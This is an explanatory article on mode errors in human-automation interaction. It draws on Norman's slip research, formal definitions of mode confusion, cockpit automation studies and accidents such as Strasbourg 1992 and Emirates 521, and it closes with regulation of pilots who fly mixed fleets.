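# Mode errors when people alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task

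## What a mode error is and why alternating invites it

A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would be right in one state of a system but happens while the system is in another. For example, a driver's car might light a small lamp in the door mirror whenever another vehicle is in the blind spot. After some months, the driver stops looking over their shoulder before changing lanes and relies on a glance at the mirror. Then the driver rents a car without the lamp, glances at the mirror, sees no light and pulls out. The driver has taken the dark mirror to mean that the lane is probably clear, as it did in their own car, but the rental car has no lamp to warn them if it isn't.

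Mode errors have long been studied in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and many of the early examples come from text editors and cockpits. The problem is more widespread now because many people do the same task sometimes with an automated aid and sometimes without it. Pilots change aircraft type, doctors have software to mark suspicious spots in a scan only on some days, and programmers lose their coding assistant when the service goes down. Unlike people who always or never have the aid, those who alternate need two ways of working and must also know which one to use at a given moment.

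### Modes, errors and beliefs

A *mode* is a state of a system in which the same action, or lack of action, has a different result than in another state. For example, the same key types a lowercase letter with caps lock off and a capital with it on. The name "mode error" comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes an experimental editor in which a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the deletion.

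Norman, a psychologist, examined about 1,000 slips, about 200 of them from a personal collection, and most of the mode errors in that collection involved computers. Several occurred without any single machine changing state. People typed the symbol that one editor required at the end of a text while using other systems that didn't need it. Somebody tried to push the carriage by hand on a typewriter whose carriage did not move. Norman counted these as mode errors too, so moving from a machine with an aid to one without can count as a change of mode, even though neither machine has changed. The collection shows that competent people make such errors, but not how often, since it includes only slips that somebody noticed.

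Researchers disagree about whether a mode error is a slip. Norman's later *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines slips as cases where the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. That fits the driver, who meant to change lane safely. But Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, find the label problematic because they see a mode error as both a faulty action and a misreading of the situation, in which the person has lost track of what the device is doing. The misreading is more important here because carrying out the action more carefully does not correct it.

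*Mode confusion* is a user's false belief, or lack of any belief, about which mode is active. Its opposite, *mode awareness*, means knowing which mode is active, what it does and what it will do next. The idea that awareness includes what the mode will do next comes from Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They drew on studies of airline pilots and argued that the idea of mode error taken from text editors had become too narrow. An early word processor did nothing until somebody pressed a key, so a user could err only by acting. Automation that runs by itself for long stretches also lets people err by omission, when they fail to step in. The driver in the rental car makes only an error of omission, by not looking over the shoulder.

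A *mode indicator* is a light, word, sound or vibration that signals which mode is active. A *silent failure* occurs when an aid stops or does not run, without a signal that the user notices.

### A formal definition

Most writers define these ideas loosely. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, set out to give them mathematical form, partly so that software could search a design for trouble. They describe a machine purely from the outside, through the events that happen around it. A *failure*, in the notation they use, is a pair (s, X), where s is a sequence of events that has taken place and X is a set of events that the machine may then refuse to perform. A machine P *refines* a description S if P can do nothing, and refuse nothing, that S does not already allow:

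traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

Here traces(P) is the set of event sequences that P can perform. Let S be what the user expects and P what the user perceives of the real machine, both limited to what matters for safety. A mode confusion occurs exactly when P does not refine S. The paper's everyday example is a telephone. After dialling, a caller expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and either one satisfies that expectation. A telephone that gave neither, or that began to ring itself, would break the refinement relation. In this scheme, a mode is a set of possible future behaviours, so two states are different modes only if the machine's possible future behaviour differs in a way that matters for safety.

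The scheme shows how a user can be wrong about the machine's mode for some time before an output surprises them. In one worked example, the real machine has four modes and the user's mental model has only three. For one sequence of four inputs, every output matches the user's expectations. For a second sequence, the machine's mode differs from the one the user's model predicts after the second input, but the outputs still match until the fourth. Similarly, the driver may be wrong about the rental car for an hour before another vehicle happens to be in the blind spot.

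The definition is also narrower than ordinary usage in one respect. A user who expects that the warning may or may not work is not confused by either outcome, because S includes both. Bredereke and Lankenau add only that keeping several possibilities in mind can overload people. That seems right for someone who knows they are unsure whether the aid is on, but it leaves out someone who has never asked. Never having asked may be more common among people who alternate, which is why the broader definition above includes a lack of any belief.

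Bredereke and Lankenau list four sources of confusion: wrong knowledge of the machine, a simplified picture that leaves out something relevant to safety, a signal the user misses, and a lapse in keeping track. Any of these could have got the driver into trouble. Perhaps the driver assumed that all new cars have the lamp, or heard at the rental desk that this one did not and forgot.

### The crash near Strasbourg

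The standard illustration is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. A pilot sets the descent on the A320's autopilot with one knob and one small window, and a button determines whether the number is an angle or a rate. According to *Airbus A320-111*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window showed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed meant about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, at night and without sight of the ground, and struck a mountain. The French Commission of Investigation could not identify any scenario with certainty, according to its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).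 It thought a technical fault not very probable and judged two other explanations "quite probable". Either the crew believed that the autopilot was in angle mode when it was in rate mode, or they knew that it was in rate mode and dialled "33" from memory because that was the number in the briefing. Both would be mode errors, since the digits suited a mode that was not active, but only the first involves mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau give only the first explanation. The display now shows a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

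### Two directions of error

When the two modes are "aid working" and "aid not working", people can go wrong either way.

| Direction | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on absent assistance | Behaves as if the aid were working when it is off, has failed or does not cover the case | A driver used to a blind-spot warning changes lane in a rental car without looking over the shoulder |
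| Overlooked active assistance | Behaves as if the aid were off when it is working, for example by acting against it | A driver feels lane keeping turn the wheel, takes the pull for a gust of wind and steers hard against it |

Overlooking active assistance is often harmless, since two safeguards are usually better than one, but it can cause trouble when person and machine both correct for the same thing. Bredereke and Lankenau encountered a version of this problem in Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that automatically steers around obstacles. Because the user never selects this behaviour, the designers expected that a user would probably not notice it, leave the joystick where it was, and end up on the wrong track once past the obstacle. They therefore made the wheelchair return to its original heading after each detour. Bredereke and Lankenau base their argument on an analysis of the design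 and do not report a user who actually went astray.

### How habit produces the error

Norman's theory of action explains why knowledge and good intentions offer so little protection. A skilled person decides only on the main goal, such as driving home. That goal activates a set of smaller routines, which Norman calls schemas, and each routine starts when the situation matches its conditions. A strongly activated routine will start even on a fairly poor match. In Norman's example, a driver who means to stop at the fish shop reaches the point where the routes divide, follows the usual road without thinking, and arrives home without fish.

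People who use an aid first form a new routine. While the blind-spot lamp works, looking over the shoulder seldom adds anything, so skipping it to save effort is a sensible adaptation to the car. After enough repetitions, the shorter routine (glance, signal, steer) takes hardly any attention.

In the second step, similar surroundings set off the same routine. The rental car has a mirror, an indicator stalk and a lane to move into, which is enough to trigger a strong habit. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." He also quotes the psychologist James Reason, who added that a routine is more likely to intrude the more often and the more recently a person has used it. If so, someone who alternates should be most at risk in the first unassisted session after a long assisted run. The anecdotes suggest this prediction but do not test it.

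Third, there is little or no cue that help is missing. Many aids stay quiet when they have nothing to report, so an aid that is off gives the same signal as one that has found no danger. Even when a lettered indicator shows the mode, the user has to read it. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the Strasbourg report, criticised modern cockpits for showing modes in small letters and numbers that a pilot must look at directly and then decode. Woods and colleagues observe that a device's modes tend to change at a different rhythm from the user's other actions, which leaves no natural moment in the task for checking them.

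Finally, nothing alerts the person to the error. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, sorts the ways people catch their errors into three groups: they notice the action itself, they notice its outcome, or something in the situation stops them from going on. Norman retells a case of Reason's in which a man reached up to take off glasses he was not wearing, and his fingers snapped together on nothing, which made the error obvious at once. The driver who does not look over the shoulder has no odd movement to notice, nothing blocks the manoeuvre, and the outcome is nearly always fine. If, say, another vehicle is in the blind spot at one lane change in fifty, then forty-nine omissions out of fifty have no consequence, and each of them repeats the habit.

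Mode errors are therefore hard to count, because accidents and complaints reveal only the few that ended badly. The Strasbourg investigators found that pilots in training confused the two descent modes fairly often, but generally noticed and soon corrected the mistake. From reported incidents, the Commission of Investigation estimated that confusions lasting for some time occurred about once in 100,000 flying hours, and it warned that reporting systems always give figures that are too low. On the night of the crash, the usual corrections were missing because the crew could not see the ground, were concentrating on their sideways alignment with the runway, and had no ground-proximity alarm, which the FAA notes Air Inter had not installed in its fleet. The aircraft crashed about 45 seconds after it began its descent.

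### What it costs to change rules

People respond more slowly and less accurately just after switching tasks than when repeating one, even when they know the rules have changed. Psychologists measure this *switch cost* with very simple tasks. For example, a screen shows a letter beside a digit, and participants use the same two keys to classify the letter as a vowel or a consonant on some trials and the digit as odd or even on others. Time to prepare reduces the switch cost but usually does not eliminate it. People also respond more slowly in a series that mixes two tasks than in a series with only one, even on trials where the task repeats, so merely keeping two sets of rules ready slows them down.

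The mistakes occur mainly on items for which the two tasks require different keys. The participant presses the key that would have been right under the other rule, which is a small-scale mode error. But the delay is typically a fraction of a second and mostly disappears after the first trial or two, and a cue or a fixed order tells participants which task is due. The driver in the rental car had no cue and may never have begun to switch. The experiments therefore make it plausible that alternating causes delays and mistakes even under good conditions, but they don't show how large these effects are when the change of mode is easy to miss.

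### Telling a mode error from its neighbours

Bad performance without an aid can have causes other than mode errors. *Negative transfer* occurs when habits learned on one system harm performance on another. *Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task unaided, as distinct from failing to use an ability one still has. *Automation complacency* is checking an aid, or the situation it monitors, too little because one trusts the aid. These causes can usually be distinguished by asking whether the person knew which mode was active and whether they could have done the task properly if told.

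| Explanation | Did the person know the mode? | Could they have done the task properly if told? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode error through mode confusion | No | Yes |
| Mode error despite knowing the mode | Yes | Yes, but they knew already, and a habit or a remembered value intruded |
| Negative transfer | Usually yes | Not reliably, until the old habit weakens |
| Deskilling | Yes or no | No |
| Automation complacency | Yes: the aid is on | Yes, but they check too little |

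The rows overlap, and careful definitions can't fully prevent this. Negative transfer can cause a mode error, as when a driver knows that the rental car has no blind-spot warning lamp but still fails to check the blind spot out of habit. Complacency blurs into mode confusion when an aid is on but doesn't cover the situation, because the aid is then effectively off. For example, a driver may know that the blind-spot warning is working but not that it misses fast motorcycles.

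Suppose the driver in the rental car hits a motorcycle while changing lanes, and the police record that the driver did not look properly. If the driver thought the car had a warning lamp, this was mode confusion. If the driver knew it had none, they may have slipped into the routine of the other car. The driver may instead have looked but, after three years with the lamp, no longer been able to judge a motorcycle's speed from a brief glance, which would be deskilling. If the car did have a lamp but it stayed dark, complacency would be another possible cause. The accident statistics would not distinguish between these cases.

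Studies of alternation face the same difficulty when they record only how well people did. If unaided performance drops after a period with an aid, and researchers have ruled out other changes over that period, the drop is a *carryover effect*, a change in performance in one condition caused by earlier or interleaved experience of another. To find out what the person was thinking, researchers also need to measure belief and behaviour. In a driving simulator, an experimenter can stop the drive without warning and ask whether the blind-spot lamp is on. The question has to come before any near miss, because a near miss would reveal the answer. Cameras can record whether the driver's head turns, and the gaps the driver accepts after looking show how good their judgement is.

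The most informative step, and an easy one, is to tell a random half of the drivers that this car has no warning lamp. The other half should hear a general reminder to take care, since almost any announcement is likely to make people look around more. If the informed drivers resume their shoulder checks, they had the skill but didn't realize the lamp was missing. If they can state the mode correctly but still skip the check, the cause is habit. If they look and still misjudge the gap, they lack the skill. Showing that they once had it requires an earlier test of the same drivers or a comparison group that never had the lamp. Testing for complacency requires a separate trial in which the warning system is on and the experimenter makes it miss a vehicle.

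## Cockpit modes: what pilot studies and an accident showed

Airline pilots hand parts of the flying to automation and take them back many times in a flight. Researchers have watched them do this in simulators and questioned them during the simulated flights about what the automation was doing, so the studies cover what pilots knew and believed as well as how they performed.

### What the automation does

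An *autopilot* moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. An *autothrottle* moves the thrust levers, which set engine power, to hold a speed or deliver a chosen amount of thrust. A *flight management system* is a computer that stores the planned route, with its speeds and altitudes, and flies it by directing the autopilot and autothrottle.

Pilots instruct this automation in two places. On a keyboard with a small screen, they type in a whole flight path, which the computer follows from one target to the next. On a panel below the windscreen, they dial in a single heading, speed, altitude or rate of climb and press a button to select the mode that will achieve it. The typed path suits a long cruise, and the panel is better for air traffic control instructions that must take effect at once.

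A cockpit has many modes because the sideways path, the vertical path and the thrust each have their own, and several modes can do the same job in different ways. For example, one climb mode holds the rate of climb, while another holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The Boeing 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied offered at least five ways to change altitude. Abbreviations on each pilot's main display show the active modes. In Sarter and Woods's studies, pilots had the most difficulty when moving up and down between levels of automation, rather than when going from fully automatic to manual flight.

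### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the type for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

In twenty-eight reports, pilots described mode changes that they had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its permitted range, and the autopilot had switched to another mode to protect the speed. The aircraft could then start climbing or descending at a very different rate although nobody had touched the controls. Nine pilots reported that the aircraft had stayed level after reaching the point where it should have started descending. Some pilots had not realised that the altitude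 set on the panel overrides the computer's descent plan, so the aircraft stays level until somebody sets a lower altitude.

These are recollections from the 15 percent who answered, and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to answer. They show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. A surprise also doesn't always mean there was a mode error, because a pilot can be surprised without having done anything wrong.

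### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the type and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew with an instructor, who played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around situations that had caused trouble, according to the survey and 15 training sessions they had observed, and they asked questions when the pilot was not busy.

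Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but pilots did much worse on other tasks.

| Task | What the pilot needed to know or do | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle, which otherwise pushes the levers forward again below 64 knots | 16 of 20 left this out | Stated plan |
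| Say when the automatic go-around mode becomes available on landing | It does so below 2,000 feet | 5 of 20 knew | Knowledge |
| Describe how to leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | Three methods work | 3 knew all three, 7 knew none, and 7 mixed a working method with one that fails | Knowledge |
| Notice the loss of the radio beam that guides the descent | Symbols vanish from the display | Some took several minutes | Behaviour, without exact timing |
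| Activate a mode after entering a new target | The target has no effect until a suitable mode is active | 7 of 20 forgot at least once | Behaviour |
| Start a descent in approach mode | Dial in a lower altitude first | 8 of 20 forgot | Behaviour |

The aborted takeoff result mostly shows a lack of knowledge. The researchers asked about it before takeoff, so the answers record what pilots said they would do. Thirteen of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, and a reminder of the active mode would not have helped them much. Three others could explain its behavior but had not applied the explanation to the situation, which Sarter and Woods call *inert knowledge*. Of the four who answered correctly, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

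The clearest mode errors are the eleven failures to activate a mode. In seven, the pilot entered everything correctly but did not activate a mode. In the other four, the pilot used a simple mode to start the aircraft towards the target and typed the new values into the computer, but never switched to the mode that would use them. These errors show reliance on absent assistance, because the pilot acted as if the computer were flying the new path when it was not. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots treated the automation like a colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be flown. The layout may also have contributed, since the buttons that activate the computer's modes are on the panel, away from the keyboard.

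Practice seems to reduce this error. Five of the six trainees made it, nine times between them, whereas only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. But experience helped less in rare situations that left little time, such as an aborted takeoff, a sudden order to break off an approach, or the loss of the descent beam. Pilots can fly for years with a few familiar modes and seldom discover what they don't know about the others. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Surveys probably understate the problem because pilots can't report gaps they are unaware of.

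The lost beam also shows how poorly people notice something that disappears. The pilots were looking straight at the display at that stage of the flight, yet some took minutes to realise that the guidance symbols were gone. For them, the failure was silent even though it was visible on the display.

### Modes that change without a command

Cockpit automation, unlike an early text editor, can change mode without a command, when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a safety limit. For example, when a climbing 737-300 reaches its selected altitude, the autopilot switches to a mode that holds that altitude. If air traffic control then clears the aircraft to climb further, the pilot has to dial in the new altitude and reactivate a climb mode. A pilot who forgets that the mode has changed will leave out the second step, and the aircraft will stay at the old altitude. The effects of such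 an omission may not appear for some time.

An automatic mode change can also alter what the pilot's next input does. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The autopilot had already entered its altitude-acquisition mode because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its selected altitude. In that mode, selecting a lower altitude starts a descent with the engines at idle. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without expecting the mode to change, and the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact.

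*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that late discovery of this kind is typical. Crews generally notice a misunderstanding from unexpected aircraft behaviour, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the pilot does not fully understand it, and the displays give little feedback about what it is doing or will do next.

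### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

All three conditions were present in a simulator incident during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) reconstructs the incident input by input. The crew of an MD-88, a twin-engine airliner, had just abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet. Air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

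On this aircraft, dialling in an altitude arms altitude capture, which makes the autopilot stop the climb at that altitude. Without it, the aircraft keeps climbing. Shortly before the target, the autopilot enters a separate levelling-off mode and disarms altitude capture, because the new mode now brings the climb to a smooth end.

| Input or event | What the autopilot did | What the captain probably believed |
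|---|---|---|
| The captain dials in 5,000 feet and selects a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Armed altitude capture and climbed | The aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Passing 4,000 feet, the captain presses the button for a climb at constant airspeed | Changed climb mode and kept capture armed | The aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Three seconds later, with no input | Entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed capture | Nothing has changed |
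| A tenth of a second later, the captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Left the levelling-off mode and climbed at the new rate, with capture still disarmed | The aircraft will climb faster and still stop at 5,000 feet |
| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Kept climbing | "Oops, it didn't arm" |
| The captain presses the altitude-hold button and switches off the autothrottle | Levelled off at about 5,500 feet | The aircraft will now level off |

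Turning the wheel was a mode error because it now also cancelled the level-off, whereas a moment earlier it would have changed only the rate of climb. The captain's remark is also good evidence of mode confusion, because it was wrong even about what had already happened. Capture had armed, and the autopilot had since disarmed it.

No display could have prevented the error, since nobody can read and react to a mode change in a tenth of a second, but the display could still have helped afterwards. At 4,000 feet per minute, the rest of the climb to 5,000 feet must have taken around 15 seconds. The window that normally shows an armed capture was blank throughout, so the warning was a missing indication, as it was with the lost descent beam.

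The right-hand column of the table is partly conjecture, because Rushby and colleagues did not work from an interview with the captain. They wrote down a simple model that a pilot might plausibly hold, in which capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off, and compared it with the real autopilot. The comparison is similar to Bredereke and Lankenau's formal definition. A program that tried every possible sequence of inputs found the captain's sequence in a fraction of a second. When the researchers changed the design to remove the surprise, the program found another, and the same happened after a second change, so removing all such surprises from a design is evidently harder than finding the one behind a particular incident.

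### Emirates flight 521

In a *go-around*, pilots abandon a landing, add power and climb away. Each thrust lever on the Boeing 777 has a go-around switch. If the pilot pushes the switch in flight with the autothrottle on, the autothrottle moves the levers forward to go-around thrust. The switch has no effect once the main wheels on either side have touched the runway, or once the aircraft has stayed less than two feet above it for more than three seconds. The pilot must then push the levers forward by hand. A pilot can pass between the assisted and manual versions of the manoeuvre without noticing.

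This happened at Dubai on 3 August 2016, according to *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the official report by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector. A Boeing 777 was arriving from Trivandrum, India, with 300 people on board. The commander was flying by hand with the autothrottle on. Hot air rising from the runway and a shift from tailwind to headwind made the aircraft float, and the commander decided to go around when it seemed unable to land in the proper zone. By then the right main wheels had touched down. One or both sets of main wheels were on the runway for about six seconds, and both pilots later said they had been unaware of it.

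| Approximate seconds from the push of the switch | Event |
|---|---|
| −11 | At 25 feet, the autothrottle mode changes from "SPD" to "IDLE" and the levers move back, as in any normal landing |
| −2.5 | The right main wheels touch the runway, and the go-around switches stop working |
| 0 | The commander pushes the switch and calls "Go-around"; the display continues to show "IDLE" |
| +2.5 | The commander calls for the flaps to move to the go-around setting |
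| +4 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 153 knots with the engines at idle |
| +8 | The commander calls for the landing gear to come up, at 58 feet and 145 knots |
| +12 | The aircraft reaches 85 feet, its highest point, at 131 knots and begins to sink |
| +15 | The commander takes the loss of speed for a sudden change of wind and starts the escape procedure for it; the display changes to "THR", for thrust |
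| +16 | The commander pushes both levers fully forward by hand |
| +18 | The aircraft hits the runway at 124 knots |

Everyone on board got out, four of them with serious injuries. A fuel tank exploded about nine minutes after the aircraft came to rest, and a panel from the wing killed a firefighter.

The main sign that the switch had not worked was that the display still read "IDLE", but neither pilot looked at it. Had the switch worked, the display would have changed to "THR", and the modes shown next to it would have changed too. The aircraft had warnings for a wrong configuration on takeoff and landing but none for a go-around with the levers at idle. The first alerts about low speed and loss of height came when the commander was already pushing the levers forward.

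Meanwhile, the aircraft still had speed from the approach and a headwind, so it climbed to 35 feet in about two seconds, much as it would have under full power. The copilot looked at the vertical speed and called "Positive climb". The commander recalled keeping a hand on the levers throughout, but did not notice that they weren't moving.

### What the investigators concluded about training and monitoring

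The pilots' training had taught them to rely on the switch. The commander had flown 54 go-arounds in the simulator, and in the normal procedure pushing the switch increased thrust. Emirates had an exercise for go-arounds after touchdown, in which trainees pushed the switch, saw that nothing happened and moved the levers by hand, but they knew beforehand that the autothrottle was off. The commander had done this exercise in 2014, but the copilot had never done it. The Air Accident Investigation Sector concluded that neither pilot fully understood the switch, and that neither Boeing nor Emirates had thoroughly addressed the situations in which it does not work. Boeing's manuals stated that the switch has no effect on the ground, but not that it can stop working just before touchdown.

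Arabian Business quotes the official finding that the crew "did not effectively scan and monitor" the main flight instruments. The go-around procedure required both pilots to verify that thrust was increasing, and both omitted this step. The investigators also criticised the procedure because this check was silent, whereas on takeoff the monitoring pilot must say "Thrust set" aloud. Neither pilot could therefore tell that the other had skipped the check. The investigators recommended adding spoken thrust checks to the go-around procedure, practising go-arounds with the switch out of action, and giving the 777 a warning for insufficient thrust.

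### Was it a mode error?

The accident fits the definition of a mode error well. Pushing the switch has different results in the air and on the ground, and the commander took the action suited to flight while the wheels were on the runway. The accident also appears to involve mode confusion, since both pilots said they had believed they were still flying. They said this in interviews after the accident, but their words and actions in the cockpit are consistent with it. At Strasbourg, by contrast, investigators could not establish what the crew had believed.

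The pilots then made an error of omission. The switch worked again once the aircraft had climbed above two feet, but someone had to push it a second time. Nobody did for about 12 seconds, because the pilots thought the autothrottle was already adding thrust. Boeing calculated that the aircraft could still have climbed away if the levers had moved forward when the commander called for gear up.

It is less certain that knowing about the touchdown would have been enough, because the commander would also have needed to remember that the switch does not work on the ground. The commander had encountered that fact once, two years earlier, in an exercise that announced it in advance. It may have been inert knowledge, like that of the three simulator pilots who could explain the autothrottle but did not think to disconnect it. Deskilling is an unlikely explanation, since the commander did eventually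 move the levers by hand.

Workload is one rival explanation. The commander described being "tunnel visioned" during the go-around, and an evaluator had used the same phrase about a simulator session in 2015. The pilots were also concentrating on not striking the tail on the runway, and air traffic control gave them a new altitude just as they were raising the gear. The investigators thought stress from the workload had probably affected both pilots. It may explain why they did not notice the touchdown or the unchanged display, but the levers stayed at idle after the push because of the switch's design.

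The other rival explanation is that the crew simply failed to follow procedure. A thrust check in the first few seconds would probably have saved the aircraft, but only by catching a mode error that had already happened. Woods and Sarter argue more generally that the fault in such accidents lies in how people and machines coordinate, and they object to blaming either human error or too much automation.

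Other Emirates crews probably omitted the thrust check too. After the accident, the airline examined 194 of its other go-arounds. In 39 percent of them, less than four seconds passed between moving the flaps and raising the gear, which the Air Accident Investigation Sector considered too short to complete the check. This is evidence of hurried procedures, not mode errors, because the autothrottle presumably supplied the thrust on those flights and the missing check made no difference.

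## Pilots who move between aircraft types

The pilots in these cases changed modes within one aircraft, but some pilots also change aircraft. In *mixed-fleet flying*, a pilot is qualified on two aircraft types, or two variants of one type, and flies both regularly. Both may appear in the same roster, according to the journal article *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*. The pilot alternates between two automated aircraft rather than between assisted and unassisted flying. The automation differs in which parts of the job it covers, how it signals what it is doing, and how it reacts when the pilot intervenes.

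An airline whose pilots can fly two aircraft types needs fewer pilots on standby and can swap a large aircraft for a smaller one without finding a new crew. It also saves on training, because some practice on one type can count towards the other. Cathay Pacific was an early user, with 55 complete crews qualified on both the Airbus A330 and the A340 when Learmount and Phelan described the practice in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*. Boeing said at the time that there was no evidence that moving between types had caused any serious accident. This offers limited reassurance, because Boeing had an interest in the answer and investigators can seldom prove that a pilot's habit came from another aircraft.

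### What the rules allow

European law requires airlines to set minimum experience, training and recent practice for pilots who fly more than one type, and a national authority must approve the arrangements. *EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rulebook, includes the standard way for airlines to comply.

| Stage | Usual limit for airline pilots |
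|---|---|
| Before training on a second type | Three months and 150 flying hours on the first |
| After the first check flight in normal service on the second type | 50 hours or 20 flights on that type alone |
| Before flying both | 500 hours in the same crew position at the same airline, and two consecutive proficiency checks |
| While flying both | At most two types that need separate licence entries, only one of them in a duty period, and recent experience on each |

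Several of these limits can be relaxed for aircraft that regulators have found sufficiently alike, and an airline may schedule both types in one duty period if its procedures leave enough time to prepare. The 50 hours on the new type presumably let pilots form new habits before they use the old ones again. For heavy helicopters, EASA says that an operator that wants pilots to fly two types in one duty period should train them on the differences at every change of type, partly in the next aircraft's cockpit or a replica of it.

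*Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (FAA, 2025) describes how the US regulator decides what pilots must learn before they move between similar aircraft. Pilots current on the first aircraft fly the second without training on it, and if they perform acceptably, the two handle enough alike to be treated as related. For airlines, the two must also come from the same manufacturer. Pilots then take the proposed training, pass a flight check and fly realistic trips with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA wants these trips because a check samples skills only in a "limited and highly structured environment". The trips are meant to reveal errors that the differences between the aircraft might cause, and the FAA advises choosing scenarios by considering how soon a pilot would discover and correct a problem.

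Both regulators grade differences from A to E according to the training each one requires. According to EASA's *Annex to Decision 2014/009/R* (2014), pilots can learn a level A difference on their own from written material. Level B requires aided instruction, level C a device that teaches the relevant system, and level D a device or aircraft in which pilots can practise whole manoeuvres. At level E, the second aircraft usually counts as a separate type with its own full course. In a sample table, EASA assigns a handout for a different layout of the air-conditioning panel. It assigns a computer lesson and a full flight simulator for a takeoff that differs in handling and in how the display shows the autothrottle engaging.

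### A deliberately hard test

The main worry behind these rules is negative transfer, in which habits from one system harm performance on another. Lyall and Wickens looked for it in *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types* (2005), which PRISM, an aviation safety firm, reproduces in part in its research brief *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014). American programmes typically let a pilot go three months without flying one of the two aircraft, so a pilot could fly one type for almost three months and be called to the other the next day. Lyall and Wickens tested a longer gap, in which pilots flew only one type for six months and then had to fly the other without any refresher training on it.

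The researchers first compared the two aircraft to find where habits from one were most likely to cause trouble in the other. They then measured performance on some of those items, including engine failures and missed approaches. Even so, only a small proportion of the items showed any harm from having flown the other aircraft, with more cases after the longer gap than after a shorter one.

The harm was concentrated in a few procedures and limits. The two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during takeoff, so their missed-approach procedures differed too, whether or not an engine had failed. Lyall and Wickens believed that harmonising these procedures would remove most of the variation they saw in the manoeuvres. Pilots also mixed up certain limits, such as the maximum crosswind and the altitude for disengaging the autopilot.

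This is good evidence that mixed-fleet flying can work for two similar aircraft from one manufacturer, because the study was designed so that negative transfer would be likely to appear if it existed. Lyall and Wickens also used a more lenient statistical standard than usual, noting that conventional tests would have missed many of the differences. This makes it less likely that they overlooked a real problem, but some of the few cases they found may be due to chance. The brief gives no count of pilots or errors, so readers can't convert "few" into a rate. Pilots may also have forgotten things about an aircraft after six months without flying it, and forgetting would look much like interference from the other type.

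The study measured pilots' performance and did not record what they believed. Pilots who have just switched aircraft normally know which one they are in, so mode confusion about the aircraft itself is unlikely. Following the other aircraft's engine-failure procedure would still be a mode error in Norman's broad sense, which counts moving to another machine as a change of mode. Misremembering a crosswind limit is closer to an ordinary confusion of facts.

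In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, Lyall and New (2005) took a similar approach to the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They separated differences that might have critical consequences from those that training and procedures could deal with, then studied the first group by observing pilots over time, partly on video.

### Evidence from instructors and a takeoff at Melbourne

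There is little research on negative transfer in any field. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*, found only about a dozen fairly recent studies, most of them done in laboratories, so they interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. Several described pilots going back to old habits under stress or surprise, and thought that pilots converting to another type might need extra training to unlearn what had worked in the previous one. These accounts are experienced instructors' recollections, recorded in the researchers' notes, so they show that the problem is familiar but not how common it is.

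The textbook author Frank Hawkins, whom PRISM also quotes, expected pilots to have little difficulty in routine flying but trouble in abnormal and emergency conditions. Lyall and Wickens's results fit that expectation, though they chose to study mainly unusual situations.

A takeoff at Melbourne on 20 March 2009 suggests that alternating can also do harm without any mode error. The first officer of an Emirates Airbus A340-500 bound for Dubai typed a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The laptop calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and the captain missed the mistake when checking. The aircraft struck its tail and failed to lift off as expected. The captain selected full power, and the aircraft became airborne three seconds later, after running past the end of the runway.

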